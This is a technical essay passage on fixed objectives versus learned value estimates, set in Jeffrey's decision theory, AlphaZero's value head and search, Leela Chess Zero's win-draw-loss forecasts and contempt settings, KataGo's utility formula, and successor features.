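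The claim does not apply directly to Jeffrey's theory. Aronowitz notes that desirabilities in that theory do not depend on how one divides the possibilities, and she excludes ideal agents from her argument. She also accepts that if a designer fixes the reward first and then picks the division that serves it best, as with a robot that walks through hedge mazes, the values lie in the reward alone. Her argument applies more to agents that learn their own divisions. If she is right, a new way of describing the world can push such an agent to change its values, so even the explicit reward might not be a complete and fixed account of them.

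By contrast, de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that the agent's target is fixed but distinct from the reward signal. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward signal both updates the agent's estimates and defines what the agent should maximise. De Font-Reaulx thinks that in people and animals, separate things play these two roles. On his view, a pleasant taste is evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, much as a retinal signal is evidence about distance. Basic value stays fixed while the agent's estimates of it change. Someone who wants a donut and then reads that it has 600 calories may want it less, without having tasted anything. Pressing a button that produces reward signals would only create misleading evidence about basic value.

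An ordinary critic can learn to predict basic value in this way. For a small problem with a table of values, it is enough that the signal for each step equals that step's basic value on average. If basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the critic's estimates do not converge on the right values. The forum post *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* had proposed a similar idea earlier. A reader raised the case of a sadist who feels good when hurting people but does not want to hurt them, and avoids doing so.

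Basic value, if it exists, is what an account of a fixed objective would need. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as the quantity that motivation tracks, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes an estimate of it accurate. He imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness in a world where nothing is holy. We can explain Kurt's behaviour by his estimates of holiness, but it is harder to say what would make any of them correct.

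### What learning leaves unchanged

The best reply to the Jeffrey view starts from the desirabilities of fully specified worlds, which Schwarz calls basic values (de Font-Reaulx uses the term differently). Such a world can be true in only one way, so its desirability does not depend on how probable different ways are. Causal decision theorists use the same basic values but weight them by different probabilities, based on what an act would bring about.

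*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) appears to undermine this reply. It shows that if a tautology always has a desirability of 0, even the desirabilities of fully specified worlds change as the agent learns. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day is barely pleased to hear that they will, but would be devastated to hear that they won't.

The door example, this time without fumbling, shows how much of this dependence on beliefs is a matter of scale. Suppose the agent is going to try the door and is uncertain only about whether the prize is there. When the probability of a prize is 0.3, the average is 3, so on Jeffrey's scale finding the prize has a desirability of +7 and finding nothing has −3. When the probability rises to 0.8, the average is 8, and the desirabilities become +2 and −8. The gap is 10 both times, and if the zero had not moved, the values would have stayed at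 10 and 0. Schwarz compares the choice between such scales to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* likewise accepts that the ranking of worlds need not change.

Moving the zero cannot do the same for an uncertain proposition. Trying the door goes from 2 worse than a sure reward of 5 to 3 better, on either scale. The desirability of trying the door therefore fails the learning test from the first section, though the desirabilities of the two final results can pass it.

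The reply works only if there is a level of description at which no further detail matters to the agent. Descriptions at this level don't have to specify a complete world. If the agent doesn't care how a coin lands, "the agent gets the prize" is equally desirable whether the coin lands heads or tails. Reinforcement learning has such a level by construction, because a complete sequence of rewards fixes the return. Jeffrey's theory doesn't guarantee one. If some further detail always matters to the agent, every desirability can change with the agent's beliefs, and there may be no fixed utility function to find.

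Even where the level exists, preferences alone may not determine its numbers. In the prize and trap example, the fixed values are 6, 0 and −6 under the first description and 4, 0 and −12 under the second. If the agent learns that there is something behind the door, the average is 0 under both, and the two descriptions still imply the same preferences after any such discovery. Each description contains a fixed utility function, but an observer who sees only the agent's preferences cannot tell which one the agent has.

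## AlphaZero: a value head inside a tree search

Jeffrey's desirabilities are exact averages, which no program can compute for a game as large as chess. AlphaZero estimates such an average with a neural network. It then searches ahead to check the estimate against later positions and, where the search reaches the end of the game, against the final result. The rule for scoring results, the value head and the policy are separate parts of the program, so we can follow what happens to each during a search.

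DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero in 2017 to play chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Earlier chess programs scored positions with formulas that experts had refined by hand. AlphaZero started with only the rules of each game and learned the rest by playing against itself (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

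### What the value head learns

The network, with weights θ, takes a position s and returns two outputs, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ is the policy, a probability for each legal move. The value head outputs v, which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Training starts from random weights. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game and runs a search of 800 visits before each move. It then picks a move with a probability proportional to the visits that the move received. It also adds some noise to the policy at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise ignore. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Positions from the game then serve as training examples, and the training procedure adjusts the weights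 to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error of the value head. If v is 0.6, the term is 2.56 when the player goes on to lose and 0.16 when the player wins. The average squared error is smallest when v equals the average result, so a position from which the player wins 80% of games and loses the rest should get a value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

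The second term, the cross-entropy, trains the policy. Here π is each move's share of the search visits. The term is smallest when p equals π, so the policy learns to predict, without searching, the move probabilities that the search produced after 800 visits. The third term, the regularisation, penalises large weights to reduce overfitting to particular games, and the constant c sets the size of the penalty.

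The value head therefore forecasts the results of games in which AlphaZero plays both sides and searches before every move. It learns only from final results, without bootstrapping. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* describes the same training in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, as a form of policy iteration. The search improves on the policy, and the game results are used to evaluate the improved policy. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a simplified version of this scheme converges if each search looks far enough ahead.

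Such a forecast depends on the players as well as the position. Suppose perfect play from some position leads to a draw, but when AlphaZero plays both sides at its present strength, White wins 60% of the games and draws the rest. The correct output for White is then 0.6. If AlphaZero learns in later training to hold the draw as Black, the correct output falls to 0, even though a win is still worth +1 and a draw 0.

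### How the search works

The weights do not change during a search. Instead, the program builds a tree that starts from the current position, the root, and grows with each visit. For every move a from a position s in the tree, it stores the number of visits N(s,a), an average score Q(s,a) and the policy's probability P(s,a). A visit starts at the root and, at each position, follows the move with the highest value of Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

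$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Q is high for moves that have turned out well so far. U is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves that the policy gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets its overall weight.

When a visit reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated, the network scores it. The program then works back along the path to the root, adding 1 to each move's visit count and updating its Q to the average of all the scores passed back through that move. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, a score of 0.6 for White counts as −0.6 at the positions where Black chooses. If the new position ends the game, the program uses the score given by the rules instead of the value head's. When the search is over, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, which need not be the one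 with the highest average.

Traditional chess engines use minimax, which passes back the score of the line in which both sides play their best moves. A single large evaluation error can therefore reach the root. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging evaluations, as AlphaZero does, suits a neural network better because many of its errors cancel out. However, when the search finds an important move, the average changes only gradually.

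### A small tree

Suppose White has two moves, A and B. The policy gives each a probability of 1/2, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 2, so the bonus for a move is the square root of the total number of visits, divided by one plus the visits to that move. The value head scores the position after A at 0.6 for White and the one after B at 0.2, but Black can answer A with checkmate. We assume that every visit to A after the first goes through this reply and that every visit to B returns 0.2. A move without visits has no average yet, and AlphaZero gives it a Q of 0, according to the *Alphazero Primer* by the developers of Lc0, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero.

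| Total visits | Visits to A | Average for A | Visits to B | Average for B | Most visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | none | A |
| 2 | 2 | −0.20 | 0 | none | A |
| 5 | 2 | −0.20 | 3 | 0.20 | B |
| 16 | 4 | −0.60 | 12 | 0.20 | B |
| 58 | 7 | −0.77 | 51 | 0.20 | B |
| 126 | 10 | −0.84 | 116 | 0.20 | B |

The first visit to A returns 0.6. The second reaches the checkmate and returns −1, so the average drops to −0.2. The search then turns to B, which has more visits than A from the fifth visit on. A's bonus grows while A goes unvisited, so the search occasionally returns to A and gets −1 each time. After ten visits to A, its average is (0.6 − 9)/10 = −0.84.

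The value head would still score the position after A at 0.6, because its weights have not changed. The average fell because this score is now only one of the ten values in it. A win was worth +1 and a loss −1 throughout. The search averages the nine returns of −1 instead of adding them up, so they do not count as nine losses. In the three-state example, by contrast, the agent went wrong by adding up its value over time.

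*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) shows a search from a game against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine, with snapshots of the tree from a hundred visits up to a million. AlphaZero considered moving a pawn to c6 but eventually moved a pawn to d5.

In the small tree, the correction came from the rules of chess, but in most positions it has to come from the network. If Black's reply had led to a position twenty moves from checkmate, the search might never have reached the mate. The average for A would then have fallen only if the value head had scored the later positions as bad for White. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that the search improves on the policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough.

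*Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025), which extends the method to games where both players move at once, shows that the worst error after an exhaustive search D steps deep is at most $\gamma^D$ times the worst error of the evaluator. With γ = 0.9 and ten steps, at most 35% of the worst error remains. Chess has no discounting, so γ is 1 and the bound guarantees only that the worst error does not grow.

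### Strength with and without search

Silver and colleagues measured how much search adds to AlphaGo Zero's strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. With five seconds of search per move, the program was rated 5,185. The network without lookahead was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144. If the Elo formula held over such a wide gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

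The player without search chose the move the policy rated most probable, so it did not use the value head either. The 2,130-point difference therefore measures the combined effect of the search and the value head.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero also won a match in which it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

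Search during training is no longer the only known way to reach a high level in Go. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program called QZero without it. They report that after five months of training on seven GPUs, QZero played at a level comparable to the original AlphaGo's.

### What a computation is worth

A search takes time, and the theory of the value of computation is a way to decide when that time is well spent. The basic idea is to value a computation by how much it is likely to improve the final choice. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory for computer programs in the late 1980s and early 1990s, building on work from the 1960s on the value of information.

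Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, make this precise. Each option i has a utility $U_i$, which the agent does not know. A computation provides evidence about these utilities. The agent's estimate $\mu_i$ is the expected utility of option i given the results so far, and an agent that stops computing takes the option with the highest estimate. If the agent can do only one more computation before it acts, the net value of that computation is

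$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_i \mu_i^{\text{after}}\bigr] - \max_i \mu_i^{\text{now}} - \text{cost}.$$

Suppose that, before any search, the estimate of 0.6 for move A stands for an 80% chance that A wins (+1) and a 20% chance that it loses (−1), and that move B is worth exactly 0.2. If the agent acts without checking further, it plays A and expects 0.6. If it first checks whether A wins, it plays A 80% of the time and gets +1, and plays B the other 20% and gets 0.2. The average is 0.84, so the check adds 0.24, before subtracting anything for the computation it uses. If B's value were uncertain instead, a check that could only show whether it was 0.1 or 0.3 would add nothing, because the agent would play A either way.

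Hay and colleagues also prove that if an agent computes optimally, its expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility subtracted for each computation. In the example, perfect information is worth 0.24. If each computation subtracts 0.01, the agent should do at most 24 on average.

The calculation makes sense only if utilities stay fixed while estimates change. When the agent finds the checkmate, its highest estimate drops from 0.6 to 0.2. If the estimates were utilities, the agent would have made itself 0.4 worse off by looking. If utilities are fixed, it has avoided a move worth −1 and found one worth 0.2. An agent of Jeffrey's kind can do the same calculation with desirabilities only if it holds the desirabilities of winning and losing fixed. The theory therefore assumes a distinction between a utility and an estimate of it. Because it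 takes the utilities as given, it cannot show that AlphaZero or any other program has them.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) applies the same principle to tree search and other algorithms in which a computation matters only through its effect on the final decision. A simulated win inside the search has no value by itself. Hay and colleagues use this point to criticise the usual rules for choosing which move to explore, which come from the theory of bandit problems. In those problems, a gambler loses money with every pull of a bad slot machine. In a search, exploring a bad move usually takes no more computation than exploring a good one. A bandit rule therefore avoids moves with low estimates more than it should, and it doesn't specify when to stop. In their experiments, including some in Go, rules based on the value of computation did better. AlphaZero's selection rule also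 comes from the bandit rules, and in training its searches stop after a fixed number of visits.

### Gwern and Turner on what AlphaZero optimises

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, and Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, debated online whether AlphaZero optimises its reward. Turner had earlier argued that agents trained by policy gradients do not aim at reward. Gwern regarded programs that plan ahead, such as AlphaZero, as a clear exception.

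Gwern argues that if the search ran for as long as necessary, the tree would contain every possible continuation of the game, the rules would score the end of each one, and errors in the value head would no longer matter. On this view the network is a cache, a store of earlier answers that saves work, and adding a cache to a program does not change what the program computes. Gwern also argues that the network's estimates come from the reward, because training fits them to results and corrects them when they are wrong.

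Gwern also cited how such programs play Go. When ahead, they give up territory to make the win safer, and when behind, they take large risks. This fits a reward that counts wins and ignores the margin, and it would be odd in a program trying to collect territory.

Liu and Wang describe a related behavior in earlier Go programs, which stopped competing for every point once the result was hard to change. To encourage more active play, Liu and Wang gave QZero a reward of $5 + 2\log_{10}(1 + m)$ for a win by m points, so a win by about 9 points is worth 7 and a win by about 99 points is worth 9.

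Turner replied that AlphaZero learns its evaluator from the reward and then searches with that evaluator, and that this does not make the program as a whole optimise the reward directly. He agreed that a search would optimise the reward if it applied the reward directly at the end of every line of play, but he thought most of the optimising in AlphaZero comes from the learned evaluator. Training may have led that evaluator to track something that correlated with reward, such as capturing pieces or even winning, rather than the reward signal itself.

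The disagreement may be partly about words, as Turner allowed. Gwern was describing what the search tends toward, while Turner was describing which part of the program contributes most. For much of a chess game, Turner's description fits better. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are roughly 6 × 10^14 ways to play the next ten moves (five by each side). At 60,000 positions a second, AlphaZero would need more than 300 years to score them all. Its search is selective and looks further along promising lines, but early in the game the value head still scores nearly every position the search reaches. Near the end of a game, many visits reach an actual result, so Gwern's description fits better.

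A learned evaluator may still track winning. Suppose the value head overrated captured pieces. AlphaZero would then lose some games that the value head had scored as wins, and training to reduce the squared error would lower those scores. The bias could last only where captures correlate with winning in self-play, or where the exceptions are too rare to affect training. Some such errors survive deep search, as the weaknesses of the Go program KataGo show.

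The Elo ratings cannot show how much each part contributes, because the player without search also lacked the value head. A better experiment would damage the value head, for instance by adding a bonus for captured pieces, and measure how many visits the search needs before it plays the right moves again.

### What the convergence proofs assume

Gwern's argument depends on the search converging on the best move. The usual citation for this is Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), which introduced a tree search called UCT. Its exploration bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln N(s)/N(s,a)}$, where N(s) is the number of visits to the position and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried move a there. The paper claims that, with enough visits, UCT finds the best action in problems that end after a limited number of steps or discount later rewards.

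The proof works upwards from the bottom of the tree. Once the search has settled on the best actions lower down, the average scores passed up from there are stable, and choosing an action at the position above becomes an ordinary bandit problem. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) adapts the proof, under the assumptions that rewards are bounded and that averages eventually settle.

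*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, 2019) argues that the original proof is incomplete. The logarithm in the bonus comes from results about independent samples. In a tree, the scores that reach a position are not independent, because they depend on which actions the search tries further down, and those actions change as the search proceeds. Shah instead proves convergence for a bonus that grows as a power of the number of visits. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the first such results covered problems without chance events, and later work extended them to include chance.

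Shah's theorem does not strictly apply to AlphaZero, although AlphaZero meets several of its assumptions. AlphaZero's rewards lie between −1 and +1, its games end, and it knows the exact rules. Its bonus also grows as a power of the number of visits (the square root), and Shah notes that AlphaGo Zero uses a similar form. But the theorem is about a single decision-maker with discounted costs, while chess has two players and no discounting. AlphaZero also multiplies its bonus by the policy's probability, and in the version that *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) describes, $c_{\text{puct}}$ grows with the logarithm of the number of visits.

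The selection formula still makes convergence plausible. If the search stopped visiting a move, the square root in that move's bonus would grow without limit, while all the averages stay between −1 and +1. The search must therefore eventually return to the move, as long as the policy gives it a probability above zero. In the small tree, the true score of A is 1.2 below that of B, so A receives about $\sqrt{N}/1.2$ of the first $N$ visits, or about 830 out of a million. A's average approaches −1, and its share of the visits approaches zero.

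*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the same process more generally. It shows that AlphaZero's visit counts closely follow a compromise between choosing actions with high scores and staying close to the learned policy. The policy's influence shrinks as visits accumulate.

Convergence may nevertheless take an extremely long time. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, by Coquelin and Munos, gives an example in which an agent can stop or continue at each of D steps. If D is 10, stopping at once earns 0.9, stopping one step later earns 0.8, and so on down to 0, but continuing to the end earns 1. Almost all the early search results therefore favor stopping, even though continuing to the end is best. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, by Orseau and Munos (2024), proves that AlphaZero's search can take a number of visits that grows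 roughly like $2^{2^D}$, apart from smaller terms in the exponent. This expression is about 4 billion for D = 5 and about 1.8 × 10^19 for D = 6.

The example is deliberately hard. Orseau and Munos note that their result would not apply to a program that never revisits a finished line, which is possible when no chance is involved. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) uses the same example but warns against concluding that other methods are better in general, particularly in games with an opponent. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) observes that worst-case results do not explain why tree search does well in Go with limited visits.

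Gwern is therefore probably right about what the search would eventually reach, but the proofs do not show that it gets close to that in a real game. AlphaZero probably plays better with more time in large part because its value head is already accurate in most of the positions it has to score.

### The three tests

AlphaZero's policy is the easiest candidate to rule out as a fixed objective. In the small tree, the policy gave A and B equal probabilities, but the search made 116 of its 126 visits to B. Training would treat this difference as an error and move the policy's probabilities towards B. If the policy were the objective, following it as it stands would leave no error to correct and nothing for the search to improve, so the policy fails the error test and the computation test.

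The value head fails the learning test because its weights change in training as AlphaZero's play improves, even though the aim of the game does not. The weights stay the same during a search, but freezing them permanently would not make the value head a utility function. If the objective were to reach the position with the highest score from the value head, A would still be the right move after the search had found the checkmate, since the position after A would still score 0.6. The score could not be wrong under that objective, and more search would move AlphaZero's choices away from it. If AlphaZero also collected this score after every move, it would have the same reason to delay winning as the agent that stayed at the means.

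The reward passes the learning test because the scores for a win, a draw and a loss stay the same throughout search and training. It also provides a standard for judging the value head's scores, which can be wrong in two ways. A score of 0.6 is wrong as a forecast of AlphaZero's games against itself if the average result of those games is different, and wrong as a judgement about best play if Black can force a win.

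The reward passes the computation test if the search reaches the end of the game, or if the value head is accurate enough in the positions where the search stops. In either case, searching longer moves AlphaZero's choices towards winning. AlphaZero's rating in chess and shogi rose as it got more time per move, so at least one of these conditions seems to hold in ordinary play. However, ratings are averages over many games and could hide positions in which more search does not help.

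## Leela Chess Zero and KataGo: predicting outcomes first and scoring them afterwards

AlphaZero's value head returns a single number, so a score of 0 can mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing. Two open-source engines that follow AlphaZero's design give more detailed forecasts. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, and the Go engine KataGo predicts the final margin as well as the winner. Each engine then uses a formula to turn the forecast into a score for the search. The formula looks like a utility function because it assigns a number to each outcome and a user can change it without retraining the network. But even with a new formula, the forecasts still come from games in which both players were pursuing a particular objective.

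### Separate probabilities for wins, draws and losses

Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* explains that Lc0's value head originally gave a single expected score, so a draw was counted as half a win before the network made any prediction. The developers changed the head in February 2019, and all networks since that July give separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

The developers published a sample output of 395, 324 and 281 per thousand for a win, a draw and a loss. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, White's expected score is 0.395 + 0.162 = 0.557 points. On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to 1, that is 0.395 − 0.281 = 0.114, which is slightly good for White. In Armageddon chess, a draw counts as a win for Black, so the same forecast gives White a bad score of 0.395 − 0.324 − 0.281 = −0.210.

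An engine with only the 0.114 could not have done the second calculation. The table shows three forecasts that all give 0.114 under ordinary scoring. The first is the developers' example, and the other two are invented.

| Win | Draw | Loss | Score if a draw is worth 0 | Score if a draw is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.395 | 0.324 | 0.281 | 0.114 | −0.210 |
| 0.114 | 0.886 | 0 | 0.114 | −0.772 |
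| 0.557 | 0 | 0.443 | 0.114 | 0.114 |

The extra detail also helps people who follow games with an engine. Two drawn games from the final of a 2020 engine championship would have looked alike if viewers had seen only a single score near zero. In one, Stockfish rated the position exactly even from move 22 onwards, while Lc0 put the chance of a draw below one half until move 50 and gave both sides a good chance of winning. In the other, Lc0 gave a draw a very high probability from early on.

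### What a new draw score leaves unchanged

In March 2020, Leela's developers added a setting for the value of a draw, so that the search could favor or avoid draws. In its later form, the setting gives the value from White's point of view, with 0 for ordinary scoring and −1 for Armageddon scoring, where a draw counts as a loss for White. They also did a test run of only Armageddon games.

The setting worked less well than hoped. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, it had little effect on the engine's choice of openings, and its Armageddon results suffered because White has too small a chance of beating a strong modern engine from the starting position. The poor Armageddon results have more to do with chess than with the method, because a scoring rule cannot create winning chances that the position lacks.

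The small effect on openings may have a different cause. The network's probabilities describe games between players who try to maximize the ordinary score. Suppose White can reach a position with a choice between a certain draw and a gamble that wins 40% of the time and loses 60%. Under ordinary scoring, the draw is worth 0 and the gamble −0.2, so White takes the draw. A network trained on such games will correctly predict that the position always ends in a draw.

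Suppose a draw now counts as a loss. Scoring the network's forecast this way gives the position a value of −1. But a player with the new objective would choose the gamble, so the position is really worth −0.2. If White's only alternative is a position worth −0.4, where White wins 30% of the time and loses 70%, the engine will choose that alternative even though the first position is better.

A search that reaches the choice between the draw and the gamble will correct this mistake, because it scores both options by the new rule. Beyond that point, it relies on forecasts about players who are content with a draw. In Armageddon chess, these forecasts are also wrong about Black, who has more reason than usual to aim for a draw. Training only on Armageddon games would remove the mismatch, but the network would then be wrong about ordinary chess.

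### Contempt as a belief about the opponent

A player facing a weaker opponent may want to avoid quiet positions that lead to a draw. Chess programmers call a setting for this "contempt". One way to implement it is to lower the value of a draw. Version 0.30 of Lc0 instead adjusts the probabilities of a win, draw and loss according to the players' Elo ratings. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes it as telling the engine that its opponent is, say, 400 points weaker and asking for openings that give the best chance of winning (Sadler, in *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*).

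Both approaches can lead to the same move. In an invented example, a quiet move wins 30% of games against an equal opponent, draws 60% and loses 10%, while a sharp move wins 45%, draws 5% and loses 50%. Against a weaker opponent, the quiet move wins 35%, draws 60% and loses 5%, while the sharp move wins 65%, draws 5% and loses 30%.

| Opponent | Value of a draw | Quiet move | Sharp move |
|---|---|---|---|
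| Equal | 0 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Equal | −1 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Weaker | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The engine switches to the sharp move if a draw is worth less or if the opponent is weaker. An observer who sees only the move can't tell a change of preference from a change of belief, which is the problem Jeffrey's theory raised. With Lc0, we can check the settings. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* lists a contempt of 450 and a draw score of 0 for a bot that starts each game without one of its knights. Draws therefore have their ordinary value, and the adjustment is to the bot's estimate of its opponent.

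An engine's assumptions about its opponent can be wrong. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* reports that the rating model in version 0.30 was poorly suited to ordinary ratings, so a user had to enter 2750 and 2550 to simulate a game between players rated 2700 and 2300. The developers could correct this by checking the model against how often real 2700 players beat 2300 players. The value of −1 for a draw in Armageddon chess can't be proved wrong by game results, because the rules of the format fix it.

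Contempt does not affect the policy, which still gives high probabilities to the moves that did well in ordinary training games. The search tries those moves first, so in a short search the recommended line may be one of the engine's usual openings. The developers therefore advise searching at least 10,000 nodes, or positions, to get the intended effect. The adjusted probabilities also do not weaken the search, so an engine set to forecast games between moderate players will still find combinations that such players would miss.

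### KataGo's utility formula

KataGo's developer, David Wu, wrote a utility function into the program. Go players count the points that each side holds at the end, and the second player receives some extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second. Any margin is enough to win. But Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, wanted an engine that would also care about the margin, which makes it more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. If x is the final margin in points, KataGo's utility is

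$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right).$$

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term rises with the margin, steeply near $x_0$ and flattening out further away, and stays between −c and +c. Here b is the width of the board (19 on a full-sized board) and c sets the weight of the margin. Wu used c = 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that.

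With c = 0.4, every win has a utility above 0.6 and every loss a utility below −0.6, so no margin can make a loss better than a win. But the engine can choose a move with a slightly lower chance of winning if its expected margin is large enough. A result 10 points above $x_0$ adds about 0.12 to the utility. Each extra percentage point of winning chance adds 0.02, so the 10 points add as much utility as about 6 percentage points of winning chance.

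KataGo averages this utility over possible results. Its network predicts the chance of winning, which gives the average of the first term. The network also predicts the mean and spread of the final margin, and the program averages the second term over a bell curve with that mean and spread. Beliefs enter the calculation through the predictions, and preferences through u.

However, one number in u, $x_0$, also comes from the predictions. At the start of each search, KataGo sets $x_0$ to the margin its network expects from the current position. Wu chose this so that the engine would favor simple, likely gains near the expected result over large, improbable ones. As a side effect, the utility function changes when the forecast does.

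Suppose KataGo is certain to win and has to choose between winning by exactly 10 points and an even chance of winning by 1 or by 21. The table gives the expected utilities on a full-sized board with c = 0.4.

| $x_0$ | Win by 10 for certain | Even chance of winning by 1 or 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.123 | 1.113 |
| 20 | 0.877 | 0.907 |

The certain win is better when $x_0$ is 0, but the gamble is better when $x_0$ is 20, even though the possible results and their probabilities are the same. Moving $x_0$ shifts a curve sideways, which changes some of the gaps between outcomes more than others. By contrast, moving the zero of Jeffrey's desirabilities changed every outcome by the same amount, so it changed no choice. A larger margin is better than a smaller one wherever $x_0$ is, but how much risk the engine accepts depends on its forecast.

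Later versions reduce this dependence. KataGo's *gtp example*, a sample settings file from 2024, gives winning a weight of 1.0, a "static" score term 0.10 and a "dynamic" score term 0.30. The program moves the centre of the dynamic term 20% of the way back towards zero. Users can change all these weights. The weights used for play have also differed from those used for training. In *A new run of KataGo released*, a forum thread from around the start of 2020, Wu gives the default static and dynamic weights as 0.2 and 0.2 for play, and 0.0 and 0.4 for training.

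### Points that KataGo expects to give away

The predicted margin also depends on how the engine plays. Wu gave an example when replying in another forum thread, *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?* (2019). If a player passes on the first move, the two sides in effect swap roles, and fair compensation would be about 14 points, but KataGo estimated the loss at 20. Wu attributed the difference to risks that the network predicted the player who was behind would take later in the game. These would improve the chance of winning but lose another 6 points on average.

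In his second example, a player is about to lose by 4 points. A safe move leads to exactly that result. A risky move gives a slim chance of winning but loses by 20 on average, and KataGo plays it because it selects moves mainly for their chance of winning. The forecast of −20 is then accurate for KataGo's own games, but −4 is more useful to a player who wants to know how far behind they are.

Wu also planned to train the network to predict the number of points that would make the game fair. He expected this number to vary less between versions, because training runs differed slightly in how aggressively they played and these differences added up over a game. Users would see the new number, but he kept the old one for the utility calculation because he worried that replacing it might break the mathematics of adding the two terms. This seems right, since the engine averages utility over the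 games it will actually play, and the fair-game number isn't the average margin of those games.

An engine trained only to maximize its margin would play differently and need different forecasts. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained one on a small board, using an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero and replacing the win-or-loss result with the final margin. In balanced positions, the engine often played to extend its lead when it could have won narrowly, and lost as a result. A strong amateur beat it in 14 of 15 games. It was also weaker than a comparable engine trained to win, and Pasqualini and colleagues think its training stalled too early. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the objective from the difficulty of learning it. Still, KataGo's margin forecasts come from games played mainly to win, so they would poorly predict how this engine's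 games would end.

### Successor features

Reinforcement learning has a general version of Lc0's three probabilities. In 1993, Peter Dayan proposed that an agent could learn how often it would visit each state in the future, with later visits discounted, and keep this separate from the reward for each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its reward and adding the results gives the value function. The list of visits becomes too long when there are many states, so in 2017 André Barreto and colleagues replaced it with a shorter list of features, such as how much fuel a step uses or whether it ends in a win. They called the predicted totals of these features successor features.

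Suppose the reward for each step is a weighted sum of its features, $r = \boldsymbol{\phi} \cdot \mathbf{w}$, where $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ lists the features and $\mathbf{w}$ their weights. Then

$$\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \boldsymbol{\phi}_{t+k+1} \,\Big|\, s, a;\, \pi\Bigr], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot \mathbf{w}.$$

The agent learns $\boldsymbol{\psi}$ from experience, the same way it would learn Q. For Lc0, the features are "the game ends in a win", "the game ends in a draw" and "the game ends in a loss". Their predicted totals from the sample position are 0.395, 0.324 and 0.281. Weights of 1, 0 and −1 give 0.114, and weights of 1, −1 and −1 give −0.210.

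This separation is also incomplete, because $\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}$ is specific to the policy π. New weights give the correct value of the old policy under the new reward, but not the value of the best policy for that reward. In the earlier example, a player who always takes the draw has totals of 0, 1 and 0, and changing the weights can't turn these into the 0.4, 0 and 0.6 of a player who gambles.

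Barreto and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping successor features for several policies. When the weights change, the agent scores each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score. They proved that, if the predictions are accurate, the resulting policy does at least as well under the new weights as any of the stored policies. An agent that had stored a drawing policy and a gambling one would value the position at −0.2, while an agent with only the drawing policy would still value it at −1.

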